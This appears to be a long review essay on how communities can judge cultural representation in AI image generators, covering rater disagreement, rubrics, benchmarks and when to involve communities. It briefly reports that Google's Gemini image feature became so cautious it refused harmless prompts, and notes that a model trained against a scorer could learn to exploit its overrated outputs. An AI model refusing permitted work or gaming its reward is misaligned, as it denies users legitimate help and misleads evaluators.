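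Some evidence suggests that it matters where in a country people are recruited. *Going PLACES* (2026) asked people in the Global South to provoke failures in image generators, and deliberately recruited beyond the major cities. It collected about 26,000 failures, each with an explanation of the harm, and found local problems that less localised methods miss. A panel from the capital would presumably have missed some of them too.

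### One picture and ten raters

Suppose ten people from one country rate a generated picture of a national holiday. Seven are content with it. The other three, the only raters from a religious minority, are offended because the only man wearing their traditional dress is serving food to everybody else. A tester could settle this disagreement in at least five ways.

| Method | What the tester reports | What readers don't learn |
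|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | The picture is acceptable | Every minority rater objected |
| Dropping contested criteria | The picture meets the rubric, which has no rule about who serves whom | Some raters wanted such a rule |
| One authorised lead | A single mark, high or low depending on the lead | Opinion was split |
| Deliberation | An agreed verdict, if the group reaches one | Who gave way, and why |
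| Separate scores | Majority: 7 of 7 content. Minority: 0 of 3 content | Whether to publish the picture |

A **majority vote** ignores who made the three objections. There are 120 ways to choose three people from ten, so if offence had nothing to do with religion, the chance that the objectors would be exactly the three minority members would be 1 in 120. (This is weaker evidence if the tester also checks age, gender and region, because one of these could match the objections by chance.) Recruiting more raters makes the minority more likely to be outvoted. If 30% of a population objects to an image, a random panel of three will have a majority against it 22% of the time, a panel of five 16% of the time, and a panel of 25 only 2% of the time.

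In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers on how people label data for AI and concluded that majority voting silences minority perspectives on subjective questions. They also cite an analysis in which 42% of experiments excluded minorities before any vote, by dropping categories that contained few people while preparing the data.

**Dropping contested criteria** can overrule a majority as well as a minority, even though it looks more neutral than voting. Johnson and colleagues did this for their rubrics, after participants had disagreed about 33% of the workshop images. For example, participants disagreed about whether a picture of a guide cane with red reflective tape was appropriate, so the rubric doesn't mention tape. A cane with red tape can therefore pass, as the people who accepted the tape wanted. In the holiday example, if the numbers were reversed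 and seven raters objected while three didn't, a rule about who serves whom would still be contested, so the picture would still pass.

Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out contested criteria risks repeating dominant views, and suggest deliberation or more than one ground truth as alternatives. It would take less work to keep the contested criteria in the rubric, label them as contested and report them separately.

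**One authorised lead** settles disagreements before the rating starts. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* describes one such process. The Kenyan vision organisation, which represents more than 3,000 learners in 250 schools and colleges, held a workshop with 16 people with vision impairments. It then consulted more than 50 members on visits to urban and rural schools and colleges. A lead who has done this may know about objections that ten random raters would miss. But the consultation concerned real photographs, and the lead alone then rated the generated images. If the lead overlooks the man serving the food, the ratings won't show that other members would have noticed him.

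The choice of organisation also matters. Thieme and colleagues found their three organisations through Microsoft's connections, and acknowledge that power relations between an organisation and its members vary. An organisation for learners will care about classrooms, while an association of older blind people in Kenya might have other priorities. The scorer's results are therefore easier to defend as the view of the learners' organisation than of blind Kenyans in general.

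Deliberation works best when people disagree because some lack information. The seven satisfied raters may not have noticed the man's clothes, or may not know that people from his group have long worked as servants. Munir and colleagues cite research in which disagreement about hate speech in conflict zones reached 71%, and conclude that only discussion among local experts could resolve it. Deliberation is less likely to settle differences of taste or purpose, such as the debate over traditional and modern dress in Pakistan.

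Discussion can also produce agreement for bad reasons. Three people in a room with seven others may give way to keep the peace. A tester can partly guard against this by collecting private ratings before and after the discussion. If all ten end up with the minority's view, the minority probably gave reasons that convinced the others. If all ten end up with the majority's view, the tester should speak to the original three separately before reporting a consensus.

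**Separate scores** preserve the most information, but somebody else still has to decide what to do with the picture. They also need more raters than a single score. Even if only 37% of the minority would object, three members chosen at random would all object about one time in twenty (0.37³ = 0.05), so the three ratings are good evidence that offence is fairly common in the minority, but not that it is universal. The tester also has to decide which subgroups to score, and religion may not be the division that matters for the next picture.

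### Do members of a group agree with each other?

The best data on subgroups come from a study of harmful images. For *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 raters in 30 groups of similar size, each combining a gender, one of three age ranges and one of five ethnicities. Their dataset, DIVE, covers 1,000 pairs of prompts and generated images, and between 20 and 30 of the groups rated each pair. Raters scored how harmful they found the pair, and how harmful they thought others would find it, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (completely).

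| Average harm rating | Men | Women | Black | White | South Asian | East Asian | Latinx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To you | 0.85 | 1.08 | 1.20 | 0.77 | 1.04 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| To others | 1.24 | 1.33 | 1.35 | 1.15 | 1.36 | 1.24 | 1.32 |

Black raters saw more harm to themselves than White raters did, and women saw more than men did. The gap between Black and White raters halved when the question was about harm to other people, so a tester can make a community look more or less divided by changing a few words in the question.

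These differences are statistically significant but small compared with the disagreement between individuals. The probability that a Black rater would give a higher score than a White rater was 0.57, where 0.5 would mean no difference. Agreement among all raters was only 0.24. Rastogi and colleagues also divided the agreement within each group by its agreement with everyone else, so a result above 1 means members agree more with each other than with outsiders. The result was about 1.4 for Black raters aged 18 to 27, but between 0.8 and 1.2 for most groups. Age, gender and ethnicity are therefore fairly weak predictors of how someone will rate a particular image.

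The team then simulated ordinary safety tests, which often use three to five raters. They repeatedly drew five ratings from one group and five from everybody else, and counted the pairs that the group would probably flag as unsafe and the others would pass. Of the 450 pairs that concerned bias, the count was 24 to 28, or about 6%, for each of the South Asian, Latinx and Black groups. Munir and colleagues cite a larger effect from research on toxic comments, where changing the make-up of a simulated jury changed 14% of the verdicts. Most verdicts stayed the same in both cases, but a tester with a single panel would not know which verdicts a different panel would have changed.

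DIVE can't show how often this happens with ordinary pictures of a culture. It uses pairs chosen because earlier raters had disagreed on them, and its questions were about harm, not cultural accuracy. All the raters lived in the United States or the United Kingdom. The groups are also broad. "East Asian" includes people from the Middle East, and "South Asian" includes people from Southeast Asia, so even 30 groups hide some obvious cultural differences.

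An AI model may be a poor substitute for missing raters. When the team told a small version of Google's Gemma model which group to represent, the average correlation between its scores and that group's ratings rose from 0.02 to 0.23. The correlations were similar for every ethnicity (0.22 to 0.25), so the instruction may have improved the model's harm ratings in general without making them reflect much of any group's particular views.

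### Insiders and outsiders

In *Towards Geographic Inclusion in the Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models*, Hall, Bell and colleagues (2024) compared how people in Africa, Europe and Southeast Asia judged images, using more than 65,000 annotations. The images showed six kinds of everyday object, such as cars, cooking pots and shopfronts. Some were real photographs and the rest came from two image models that are now long out of date. In one task, each of 6,600 images went to one person in each region, who said which regions the object and the background could come from.

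People outside a region were more likely to accept a stereotype as representative of it, such as a rural scene with rudimentary infrastructure for Africa. People inside the region more often accepted images with nothing distinctive in them. One European rater recognised African backgrounds partly because "houses were not developed". A rater in Southeast Asia also relied on a stereotype, expecting Europe to look "classy or elegant".

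Hall and colleagues had one rater from each region judge each image, so a majority vote on a picture of Africa would let two outsiders overrule the only African. They advise against such votes and recommend comparing insiders' answers with outsiders', since the difference can reveal stereotyping. Their design also treats each region as a single community. Raters sometimes said that real photographs of cooking pots, taken by people living in the raters' own region, showed no cooking pot. With one rater per region, the study can't show how often people from the same region disagree in this way.

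The distinction between insiders and outsiders also applies within a country. The complaint about the holiday picture concerns how it shows the minority, so the seven raters who were content with it are outsiders on that question. If the people depicted should judge, only the other three ratings count, and all three are against the picture. But if the three had complained that the picture left their group out of a holiday everyone celebrates, both groups would have a claim to decide how the holiday should look.

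### Three reasons to listen to a rater

The right method also depends on why the tester asked for ratings. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three possible roles for the people whose ratings companies use to train language models. In the first, extension, raters apply the designers' standards to cases the designers have no time to judge, so the designers can overrule them at will. In the second, raters provide evidence, either about facts or about what a community believes or prefers. In the third, raters have authority, so the designers have a reason to follow the raters' decision even when they think it is mistaken.

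Coyne's paper is about language models, but the distinction works equally well for pictures. The table applies it to the ten raters.

| Role | Who should rate | How to combine ratings | A claim the ratings could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Usually one verdict | The picture meets the company's policy |
| Evidence about facts | People with the relevant knowledge | Usually one verdict | The man's clothes are correct |
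| Evidence about preferences | A representative sample, or people who know the community's views well | The share who hold each view | About 30% of people are offended |
| Authority | A random, representative group | Depends on what is fair | The community's representatives approved the picture |

Coyne treats offensiveness as a matter of community preferences, so testers should report the share of people offended. If 7 people out of 10 find an image inoffensive, reporting only "not offensive" would hide the 3 who disagreed. Agreement statistics such as Krippendorff's alpha are also unsuitable, because a divided community should produce divided ratings. Testers still have to catch careless raters, but they can do so without penalising dissent. Rastogi and colleagues mixed in harmless images, such as an ordinary photograph of an Irish dog, and checked whether raters marked them as harmful.

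A majority vote is easier to defend under the authority model. Coyne notes that many people accept majority rule as binding even on the losers, particularly when there are many votes and the losers could win others. That defence is weaker if the same three people lose every vote about how pictures show their own group.

The Community Scorers' developers cite the authority model to justify relying on a single lead. Coyne finds it implausible that a lone annotator has authority just by being an annotator. Coyne argues that raters can gain authority if they are a random or representative sample of the population and the designers agree to be bound by their decisions. A community lead would need a different basis, such as election or the members' consent. The leads in this project volunteered and then built their standing through consultation, which gives them a stronger claim to authority than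 a stranger but a weaker one than an elected representative.

It may be safer to treat the lead's ratings as evidence of what members prefer, because other people can then test them. Several dozen members could privately rate a sample of the same images. If their average ratings were close to the lead's, the lead's ratings would be a good guide to members' preferences.

Coyne also warns against misattribution, in which a company misrepresents how it uses its raters. A company might advertise a standard as the community's decision after removing the raters who disagreed with its staff. The company would then appear to share responsibility for the results while keeping control of them. This is close to the original objection, except that the company, rather than a faction, falsely claims to speak for a culture.

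### Benchmarks choose a judge too

Supporters of community assessment can reply that every benchmark also depends on someone's judgement, though less visibly. Somebody picks the raters, categories and software, and each choice favours some people's views. Munir and colleagues call dataset categories and automatic filters "super-annotators" because they settle many questions before a human rater sees anything. One of their examples is filtering with CLIP, which removed LGBTQ+ people and older women from datasets at higher rates than other people.

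The studies of raters support this reply. Hall and colleagues used CLIPScore to measure how well an image fitted a region, and found that generated images of Africa and Southeast Asia, which were often stereotyped, could score two to five points higher than real photographs. A benchmark using this score would have supported the outsiders' judgement even if no people had rated the images. Rastogi and colleagues compared their raters with two automatic safety classifiers and with professionals trained in safety policy, whose role is close to Coyne's extension model. All three missed many images that the diverse raters considered biased. However, the size of that gap is unreliable because the researchers had favoured images on which the professionals disagreed with the person who submitted them. In 366 of the 1,000 pairs, all five professionals had already passed the image.

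The reply shows that benchmarks aren't neutral, but it doesn't show that a community panel chooses its judges well. Researchers who use benchmarks also often make narrower claims. When CUBE's Brazilian raters said that an image showed something they might see in Brazil, Kannen and colleagues reported what those raters had said, and readers could accept that report without believing that Brazil had approved the image. Anyone who presents a community standard as the view of a whole culture needs better evidence of who was consulted and who disagreed.

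Publishing the individual ratings would help with both kinds of test. Rastogi and colleagues released theirs with each rater's demographic group, so anyone who distrusts the overall result can recompute it for women, South Asians or any other group in the data. Workshops and national panels could do the same if their members agreed and the groups were large enough to protect members' privacy. This isn't possible with a single lead, because the members' disagreements were never recorded as ratings.

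## Can community assessment cover enough cultures and models?

Consulting more members of a community makes its standard more credible but takes more work. Johnson and colleagues needed 27 people to write rubrics for six objects, or 4.5 people per object. At that rate, rubrics for the 1,000 artefacts tested in CUBE would take about 4,500 people, and rubrics for the 300,000 on its full list would take about 1.35 million.

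These figures are illustrative and assume that every object needs its own rubric and that each person attends a single one-hour workshop. If each person attended ten workshops, 450 people could do the work of 4,500 in the same total hours. The larger figure is also an unfair comparison, because CUBE doesn't test models on 300,000 artefacts either, and communities could use a sample too. With 100 objects chosen at random, a tester could estimate the share that a model draws correctly to within about ten percentage points, however long the full list is. Doing this for each of CUBE's eight countries would take 800 rubrics and 3,600 people.

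A large company could afford to pay the participants. Johnson and colleagues paid £75 per person in Britain and 500 rupees in India, so paying 4,500 people would cost £337,500 at the British rate and far less at the Indian one. Finding enough facilitators would be harder. In groups of four or five, the participants would need about 1,000 workshops, and someone who knows the culture would have to lead each one and turn the discussion into criteria.

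The number of communities is a bigger obstacle than the number of objects. Johnson and colleagues write that companies with general-purpose models have to deal with thousands of communities, and that neither their own method nor similar interviews and workshops could cover so many. The Community Scorers took longer still, because each organisation worked on its photographs and ratings for three to four months. If one research team worked with three organisations at a time, as this one did, it would need roughly 80 to 110 years to cover 1,000 communities. A hundred such teams could finish in about a year. Computing adds little time, since training each scorer took less than three and a half hours on a single graphics processor.

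### Which results expire

New image models arrive faster than communities can assess them. Google released image models in August 2025, November 2025 and February 2026 (Raisinghani, *Nano Banana 2*, 2026). OpenAI published its *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card*, a report on the model's risks and safety tests, in April 2026, and its *Deployment safety* page already lists a card for version 2.6. Johnson and colleagues finished their workshops in April 2025 and presented the results in June 2026. By then OpenAI had released two successors to GPT Image-1, the newest model in their study.

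Companies keep older models in service for a while. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 Pro Image (Nano Banana Pro)* page lists May 2027 as the earliest retirement date for the model, which Google launched in November 2025. A four-month assessment would still describe a product people were using. It would be too late to influence the launch, though, and some of its results would be more useful than others for the next model.

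| Result | Use with a new image model | What makes it out of date |
|---|---|---|
| A model's score | Only as a baseline for measuring progress | The model's replacement |
| Ratings of a model's images | Training data for a scorer | New kinds of mistakes, changed preferences |
| Written criteria | Judging the new images | New kinds of mistakes, changes in the culture |
| Photographs with explanations | Showing what the community wants | Changes in the culture or in what members want |
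| Prompts and procedure | Repeating the test | Very little |

Some evidence suggests that criteria developed from one set of models' images also work on images from other models. The generated images in the rubric workshops came only from Stable Diffusion 3 and DALL-E 3, but the finished rubrics were also useful for identifying mistakes by GPT Image-1 and Flux. The evidence for Community Scorers is weaker because their test images came from the same three models as their training images, so nobody knows yet how well they would judge a later model's images.

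Cultural change affects some criteria more than others. A rubric for the Lotus Tower should stay valid for as long as the tower stands, but clothes and streets change. One participant in the workshops run by Qadri and colleagues thought a generated image looked like "Pakistan from the 70s". Criteria for objects may need checking only every few years, but judgements about connotation probably need more frequent review.

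Ratings can also change even when the culture hasn't. When the lead of the Kenyan vision organisation rated some images again, ratings changed, mostly by a single point. The researchers think the lead may have paid closer attention the second time because there were fewer images.

### Cheaper ways to involve communities

Johnson and colleagues suggest having a language model write the rubrics and asking community members to check them. Researchers would hold full workshops only where members found serious problems. This approach needs fewer people only if enough of the machine-written rubrics pass. The table assumes that checking a rubric takes one person per object, and that a failed rubric then needs the usual 4.5 people.

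| Share of machine-written rubrics that pass | People per object | People for 1,000 objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 4.75 | 4,750 |
| Half | 3.25 | 3,250 |
| 9 in 10 | 1.45 | 1,450 |

Without checks, the 1,000 objects would take 4,500 people, so checking saves work only if more than about 22% of the rubrics pass. GPT-4o might not have reached that level, because at least four of its six rubrics had significant faults. But six objects are too few to give a reliable rate, and newer models probably write better rubrics. Checking would also take fewer people if one person could review ten rubrics in a session.

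The greater risk is that a quick check misses something. A blind person would immediately question a notetaker that needs a visual display, but an omission from a plausible list, such as the black circle on the mridangam, is harder to notice. Researchers could test this by giving machine-written rubrics to people who had not attended the workshops and counting how many known faults they found. Johnson and colleagues also suggest starting from themes from earlier studies, such as whether an object would work, and asking members only for the details. They tested neither idea as a way to save time.

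**Remote deliberation** would let people contribute when it suits them. One established method is the Delphi technique, in which participants answer questions separately, read a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own. Johnson and colleagues held their workshops online, as Qadri and colleagues did in India, so people can discuss images remotely. But everyone still had to attend at the same time, so meeting online saved little besides travel. Johnson and colleagues expect live discussion to help win participants' support and bring out deeper wishes, and they leave open how much of this a less demanding method would preserve.

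**Crowdsourced upkeep** would let volunteers revise a standard as a culture changes, much as they edit Wikidata. Neither the rubric study nor the Community Scorers study tested this. CUBE took a huge list of artefacts from Wikidata, but the list contained many errors. Johnson and colleagues also cite earlier findings that anonymous crowd workers often lack the cultural knowledge to judge images, even with reference pictures. A community organisation may be better placed to maintain a standard because it knows who its members are. The three disability organisations already control who can use their photographs.

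**Small training sets** are the best supported of the four proposals. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers*, even a small number of ratings made a scorer much better than the untrained model, and the improvement levelled off at around 300, which is few enough for one person to provide. But the levelling off also suggests that more ratings of the same kind would do little to improve the scorers' modest agreement with the leads. The study doesn't show whether 300 ratings would be as useful from someone who had not first spent months consulting members.

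### What OpenAI and Google report

The major developers could pay for much of this work, but their public documents contain little evidence that communities take part in testing their image models. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) gives the most detailed account of bias tests. OpenAI used prompts that left a person's identity open, such as "a doctor", and then used software to classify the gender, race and skin tone of the people in the images. In GPT-4o's pictures of individuals, 67% of the people appeared white, compared with 90% for DALL-E 3, and 79% appeared male, compared with 86%.

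These tests measure demographic variety, which is only a small part of cultural representation. A model could draw doctors of every skin tone in the same American-looking clinic and still score well. Qadri and colleagues also note that skin tone may not be an important distinction in many cultures. OpenAI acknowledges that its choices may not match the population of any particular region, and the company says it eventually wants images for vague prompts to reflect the user's location. OpenAI describes no role for communities in the bias tests.

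OpenAI's 2026 system cards for ChatGPT Images 2.0 and 2.5 report no demographic or cultural tests. For version 2.0, OpenAI generated 3,112 images from prompts designed to break its rules and found that 99.1% were harmless or caught by its filters. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* breaks down similar tests into categories such as sexual content, hate and violence. An image that misrepresented Kampala as a village of grass-thatched huts would presumably count as safe in every category.

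Google's documents are similar. According to Google's *Imagen 4 Model Card*, specialised teams outside the development team evaluated the model for "representation" as well as content safety. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) reports human comparisons with rival models on tasks such as rendering text, editing charts and designing infographics. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) promotes its model's ability to "reflect the world around you" and draw historically accurate scenes, but none of the published scores is for cultural representation. Neither Gemini card mentions communities setting criteria or judging images, although both refer readers to the underlying language models' cards for more detail on ethics.

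A company may run unpublished tests, and other developers may report more than these two. Google also employs people who study the problem. CUBE came mainly from Google, and four people at Google Research wrote the paper on thick evaluation. But there is no public account of whether such work affects which models Google releases.

### Rankings and how to game them

Google DeepMind publishes how its models rank against competitors in its model cards, using Elo scores based on people's choices between pairs of images. Outside organisations publish similar rankings. *Nano Banana 2 Ups Performance/Price* reports that on one public leaderboard, Google's model scored 1,264 and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 scored 1,268. Under the usual Elo formula, a four-point lead means that people would prefer the OpenAI model's picture 50.6% of the time. News coverage of such small differences suggests that a public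 ranking for cultural representation could also get developers' attention. This is one of the best practical arguments for benchmarks, since workshop reports don't rank models.

But developers can improve a score without improving much of what people see. For one of its measures of variety, OpenAI makes 20 images for each prompt and counts the prompt as varied if at least one image differs from the most common result. If a prompt for a doctor produces 19 men and one woman, it counts as varied, but someone who asks for a single picture will still get a man 95% of the time. OpenAI says it will use this measure to track progress.

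OpenAI reduces the risk by also reporting Shannon entropy, which would be 0.29 for the 19 men and one woman, compared with 1 for an even split. It also tests prompts for which variety would be wrong, such as "The founding fathers". A developer that added random diversity to every picture would score well on variety but badly on this test. A cultural benchmark could combine measures too, for example by rewarding variety in Indian breakfasts while penalising plates that mix regional dishes people don't eat together.

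Developers can also game community standards. A developer that knew the guide cane rubric could train its model on guide canes until every image passed, without improving its images of any other object. A Community Scorer may be even easier to exploit. The scorer's developers suggest using scorers to train image models, but a model rewarded for high scores could learn to produce whatever the scorer overrates. Testers can make gaming harder by keeping some objects secret until the test and replacing them afterwards. Secrecy makes it hard for members to challenge the criteria, so testers should publish each rubric after using it. They should also ask members to rate new images periodically, to check that higher scores still mean better pictures.

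### Slow standards and fast releases

Even an excellent assessment is of little use if it arrives after the decisions it was meant to inform. Qadri and colleagues accept that thick evaluation conflicts with computing's emphasis on scale, and they leave open how its results should shape model design. A supporter of benchmarks can argue that a rough score available when a company chooses between two versions of a model is more useful than a careful report eight months later.

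That is a strong argument against starting each assessment from scratch, but communities can write their criteria before the next model exists, and people could then apply them quite quickly. Suppose a tester has rubrics for 1,000 objects and makes ten images of each. If marking an image takes a minute, having three people mark each one would take 500 hours, so a team of 20 could finish in less than a week. The minute is a guess, and the markers would need to know the cultures concerned. Still, on this estimate, a company could probably test a new model against community rubrics without relying on an AI judge. It would need one mainly to filter the far larger number of images that users request every day.

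This works only for criteria that people can apply to one image at a time, and the rest would still need discussion. The workshops on thick evaluation used about 150 hours of participants' time. A large developer could easily pay for that once a year in several countries, but not for every community and every release. Johnson and colleagues warn that taking part may bring communities no immediate benefit, such as better pictures, and urge researchers to tell participants how they will use the results. A developer that invites people to a four-hour workshop should therefore be able to tell them which decision their answers could still change.

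## Should communities be involved before a model is built or after?

The earlier a developer consults a community, the more decisions the community can still change. In workshops run by Kiden and colleagues, a participant from Kenya wanted developers to consider communities' needs both before and after they build a model, because "if we only consider them after, it means it is not meaningful engagement."

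The argument for involving communities before a model is built is that the developer's most important choices have already been made by the time it is finished. The developer has picked the training pictures, captions and categories, which produce the model's defaults. Somali users can complain that a "standard breakfast" should not always be bacon and eggs, but they can't add pictures of canjeero to a training set the developer has finished using. The developer also has more reason to resist a complaint once fixing it requires expensive retraining.

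After a model launches, it is too late for communities to influence its original training data, but developers can still change other parts of the system. They train the model further on smaller sets of pictures, change how the system rewrites prompts, and filter the results. They also start work on the next model, so a complaint that comes too late for one version may still influence the next. It is therefore more useful to ask what a community can change at each stage than whether it should be involved before or after the model is built.

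| Point of entry | What a community can still change | What is already settled |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to use a culture's material | Whether pictures enter the training set | Usually, that someone will build the model |
| Collecting and captioning data | What the pictures show and what the captions call it | Often, the categories and the training method |
| Setting criteria | What counts as a good picture | Often, the training data |
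| Testing before release | Which faults the developer knows about, and perhaps the release date | The training data and the model's design |
| Reporting faults | Repairs and plans for the next version | What users have already seen |
| Filtering outputs | Which pictures reach users | What the model is able to draw |

### Collecting the data

A community can keep something out of a model completely, such as photographs of a ceremony that outsiders are not supposed to see, only if it has a say in which pictures the model is trained on. If the community objects after training, the developer can delete the photographs from its files, but the model has already learned from them. Communities rarely get that say, because developers collect most training pictures from the web in bulk.

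If a community does want its culture in the data, it can influence how specific the captions are. CUBE's developers gave World Wide Dishes, a collection of food images, as an example of community participation. *The World Wide Recipe* (Magomere, Ishida and colleagues, 2024) describes how volunteers used an online form to submit 765 dishes from 106 countries, with names in 131 languages. The paper compares the collection with World Cuisines, a larger dataset drawn from Wikipedia, which has ten entries for Italian stuffed pasta but only one for "pottage", assigned to many countries. Nigerian contributors to World Wide Dishes had submitted three different pottages, called adalu, úkwà and akìdì. The single label would not teach a model to tell them apart, however carefully Nigerians later rated its pictures.

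World Cuisines had no match for 462 of the 765 dishes. Some may have gone unmatched only because their names were spelled differently, so the number of new dishes is probably lower.

Contributors also changed what the organisers asked. Hall, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *The Human Labour of Data Work*, report that community members suggested recording details the organisers would not have thought to include, such as the utensils used for a dish and the time of day people eat it. The organisers did not decide which country a shared dish belonged to or which version was authentic.

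Early involvement doesn't make a dataset representative, though. On the project's public leaderboard, Nigeria had 103 dishes from 22 people, Algeria had 85 from four, and the Philippines had 33 from one. The Philippine entries may all be accurate, but they reflect what one person knew and chose to submit.

### Adding pictures to a finished model

World Wide Dishes was mainly a collection for testing models. In *SCoFT*, a 2024 paper, Liu, Schaldenbrand and colleagues continued the training of Stable Diffusion to see whether pictures chosen by a community can improve a model. They recruited at least five people for each of five countries (China, Korea, India, Mexico and Nigeria), all of whom had lived there for at least five years. Each person supplied 20 to 30 captioned images, either their own photographs or ones they found through Google, which gave 150 to 200 per country. The images covered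 nine categories, such as food, clothing and architecture, and the team divided each category into traditional and modern, which makes the collection less likely to show a country as only rural and traditional.

With so few pictures, a model may simply learn to copy them. The team added a penalty for memorising, and also used the original model's mistakes as examples of what to avoid. For each community picture, the original Stable Diffusion drew a scene with a similar layout, supposedly in the same country. Training then pushed the new model's image towards the community picture and away from the original model's version:

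loss = max(distance to community picture − λ × distance to original model's picture + m, 0)

The distances reflect content, such as objects, more than exact colours. The weight λ controls how strongly training moves the new image away from the original model's image, and m is a safety margin. If λ is 1 and m is 0.1, an image at a distance of 0.5 from the community picture and 0.3 from the original model's picture has a loss of 0.3, so training continues to change the model. Once those distances are 0.3 and 0.6, the loss is zero, and this part of the training no longer changes the model.

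Fifty-one people from the five countries then made 766 comparisons. They judged the model's images more culturally relevant and less offensive after ordinary training on the community pictures, and found further improvement with the full method.

This is good evidence that a community can change something important after a model is built. Stable Diffusion was already finished, and fewer than 200 pictures per country improved it. (The work on C3, the Chinese benchmark, had used 300,000.) But the study compared the new versions with the original model, not with versions trained on as many pictures picked by outsiders, so it doesn't show how much the collectors' knowledge contributed. The method also requires access to the model's parameters. Anyone can download Stable Diffusion and train it further, but a community that dislikes Gemini's pictures depends on Google to do this.

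### Setting criteria and testing before release

Criteria are most useful to a developer before training ends, because the developer can then use them to set a goal as well as to identify mistakes. The disability organisations that made the Community Libraries defined good representation first and rated generated images afterwards.

Testing before release can show whether a new version has fixed an old problem. For World Wide Dishes, Magomere and colleagues had people from six countries review pictures of their own countries' dishes. The pictures came from three models that are now old. The table gives the share of pictures that showed the correct dish.

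| Country | DALL-E 2 | DALL-E 3 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 77% | 83% | 42% |
| South Africa | 32% | 54% | 16% |
| Kenya | 23% | 39% | 16% |
| Algeria | 5% | 29% | 10% |
| Nigeria | 18% | 16% | 4% |
| Cameroon | 19% | 15% | 3% |

DALL-E 3 did better than DALL-E 2 in four countries but not in Nigeria or Cameroon. If OpenAI had asked Nigerians and Cameroonians to try DALL-E 3 before its launch, it could have learned this while it could still add pictures or delay the release. The African test sets had only 30 dishes per country, and some dishes had a single reviewer, so the lack of any clear improvement is more informative than the small declines, which may be chance.

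The reviewers also noticed that models put African food in rough clay bowls whether or not people would serve it that way, and that some dishes looked rotten. The organisers then tried to measure these problems automatically. Across the three models, Nigerian reviewers called an average of 31.5% of their images disturbing, compared with 3.1% for American reviewers.

*Going PLACES* describes a way to run such tests on a larger scale. The researchers, mostly from Google, worked with universities in Mangalore and Phagwara in India, Kano in Nigeria and Cape Coast in Ghana. Each university was to recruit up to 200 students, supervised by up to 15 staff, and produce 5,000 prompts in 12 weeks. Students attended workshops on AI safety and discussed how images might get local symbols wrong. They then wrote prompts, looked at 12 images per prompt from a mixture of models, and explained what was harmful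 in the images they reported. Supervisors checked these reports, which are the roughly 26,000 failures mentioned earlier.

Many reports concerned cultural erasure. The goddess Saraswati held a guitar instead of a veena, a traditional stringed instrument. Performers of Yakshagana, a theatre form from Karnataka, wore the costumes of a generic classical dance. A prompt for a surgeon from Ghana's Ewe people produced a white man operating on a sheep, presumably because the model interpreted "Ewe" as the English word for a female sheep. A developer could fix the surgeon image by changing how the system interprets prompts. Fixing the images of Saraswati and the dancers may require better training pictures, which are difficult to add if the test takes place a week before launch.

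The researchers compared their prompts with those from Adversarial Nibbler, an open online contest in which more than half of the participants were probably from North America. Only 83 prompts overlapped. The local tests used more languages (25 to 55 in each region, against 21 in the whole contest), and their prompts referred more often to food, places, rituals and social relationships. But a larger share of the contest's prompts contained a culturally specific term (74% against 58%). The advantage of local testing was therefore its wider range, which may be partly due to having more than eight times as many prompts.

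All the testers were students, who are younger and better educated than most people in their regions. They also disagreed with existing safety rules in ways that no technical fix could settle. In Ghana, one tester objected to a picture of Ga fishermen at work on a Tuesday, when a taboo forbids fishing, although the prompt had asked for exactly that. A history of the taboo might need such a picture, and *Going PLACES* leaves open what a model should do in these cases.

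### Gemini's correction without context

In February 2024, Google added a feature to its Gemini app that could generate images of people. Three weeks later, it paused those images. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Prabhakar Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, apologised for inaccurate or offensive images and thanked users for their feedback. The mistakes included racially diverse Nazi soldiers, which Kiden and colleagues cite as a reason to judge images in context.

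Earlier generators drew mostly white people, and Google had been trying to fix that. According to Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity*, Raghavan said Google had tuned the feature to draw varied groups of people but had not allowed for prompts where variety would be wrong. The model had also become so cautious that it refused harmless prompts.

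The episode shows the value of reports from users, who exposed the fault within three weeks. But these reports came only after the pictures had offended people, and Google withdrew a whole feature in response. The episode is weaker evidence for involving communities from the start, because nobody needs special cultural knowledge to see that the pictures of soldiers are wrong, and a routine test with historical prompts would probably have caught them. Discussion with communities would matter more for a less obvious case, such as how much variety to show at a village wedding.

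Michigan Public (2024) quotes a note in which Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised staff better launch processes, "robust evals and red-teaming" (deliberate attempts to make a system fail), and new product guidelines. These changes all apply before the next release. Communities could contribute to each one, though the quoted list doesn't mention community involvement.

Filtering comes last, and it can only remove pictures. A filter could reject a Swiss person in Bavarian shorts, but if the model has never learned what Swiss people wear, the user will get either another wrong picture or none. Filters that check prompts also have cultural gaps. *Going PLACES* tested two of them on prompts that mixed English with other languages and on their English translations. Of the prompts that each filter flagged in English, ShieldGemma missed about 39% in the mixed version and Perspective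 API about 25%. Both also flagged some mixed prompts that they passed in English. Machine translation may account for part of the difference, but speakers of these languages could tell a developer which decisions were wrong.

### The case for later involvement

People notice some faults, such as the Bavarian shorts in the Swiss pictures, only when a model produces them. Asking a community what a future model should do can also require a lot of guesswork about what the model will be able to do and who will use it.

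In *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (2024), Suresh, Tseng and colleagues extend this argument to foundation models, which are large models that others can adapt to many uses. They reviewed the ways developers seek outside opinions on these models, including paid ratings, public votes on rules, and red-teaming. They rated each method on a scale that runs from consultation, through inclusion and collaboration, to ownership. Most methods reached only consultation or inclusion.

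Suresh and colleagues call this limit the "participatory ceiling" and give two reasons for it. Companies have little incentive to share control. Also, a model meant for everyone isn't designed for any specific setting, so participants have to answer very abstract questions. For example, a teacher can say whether an AI system should value respect over clarity, but knows far more about the risks of using a tutoring program in a particular classroom.

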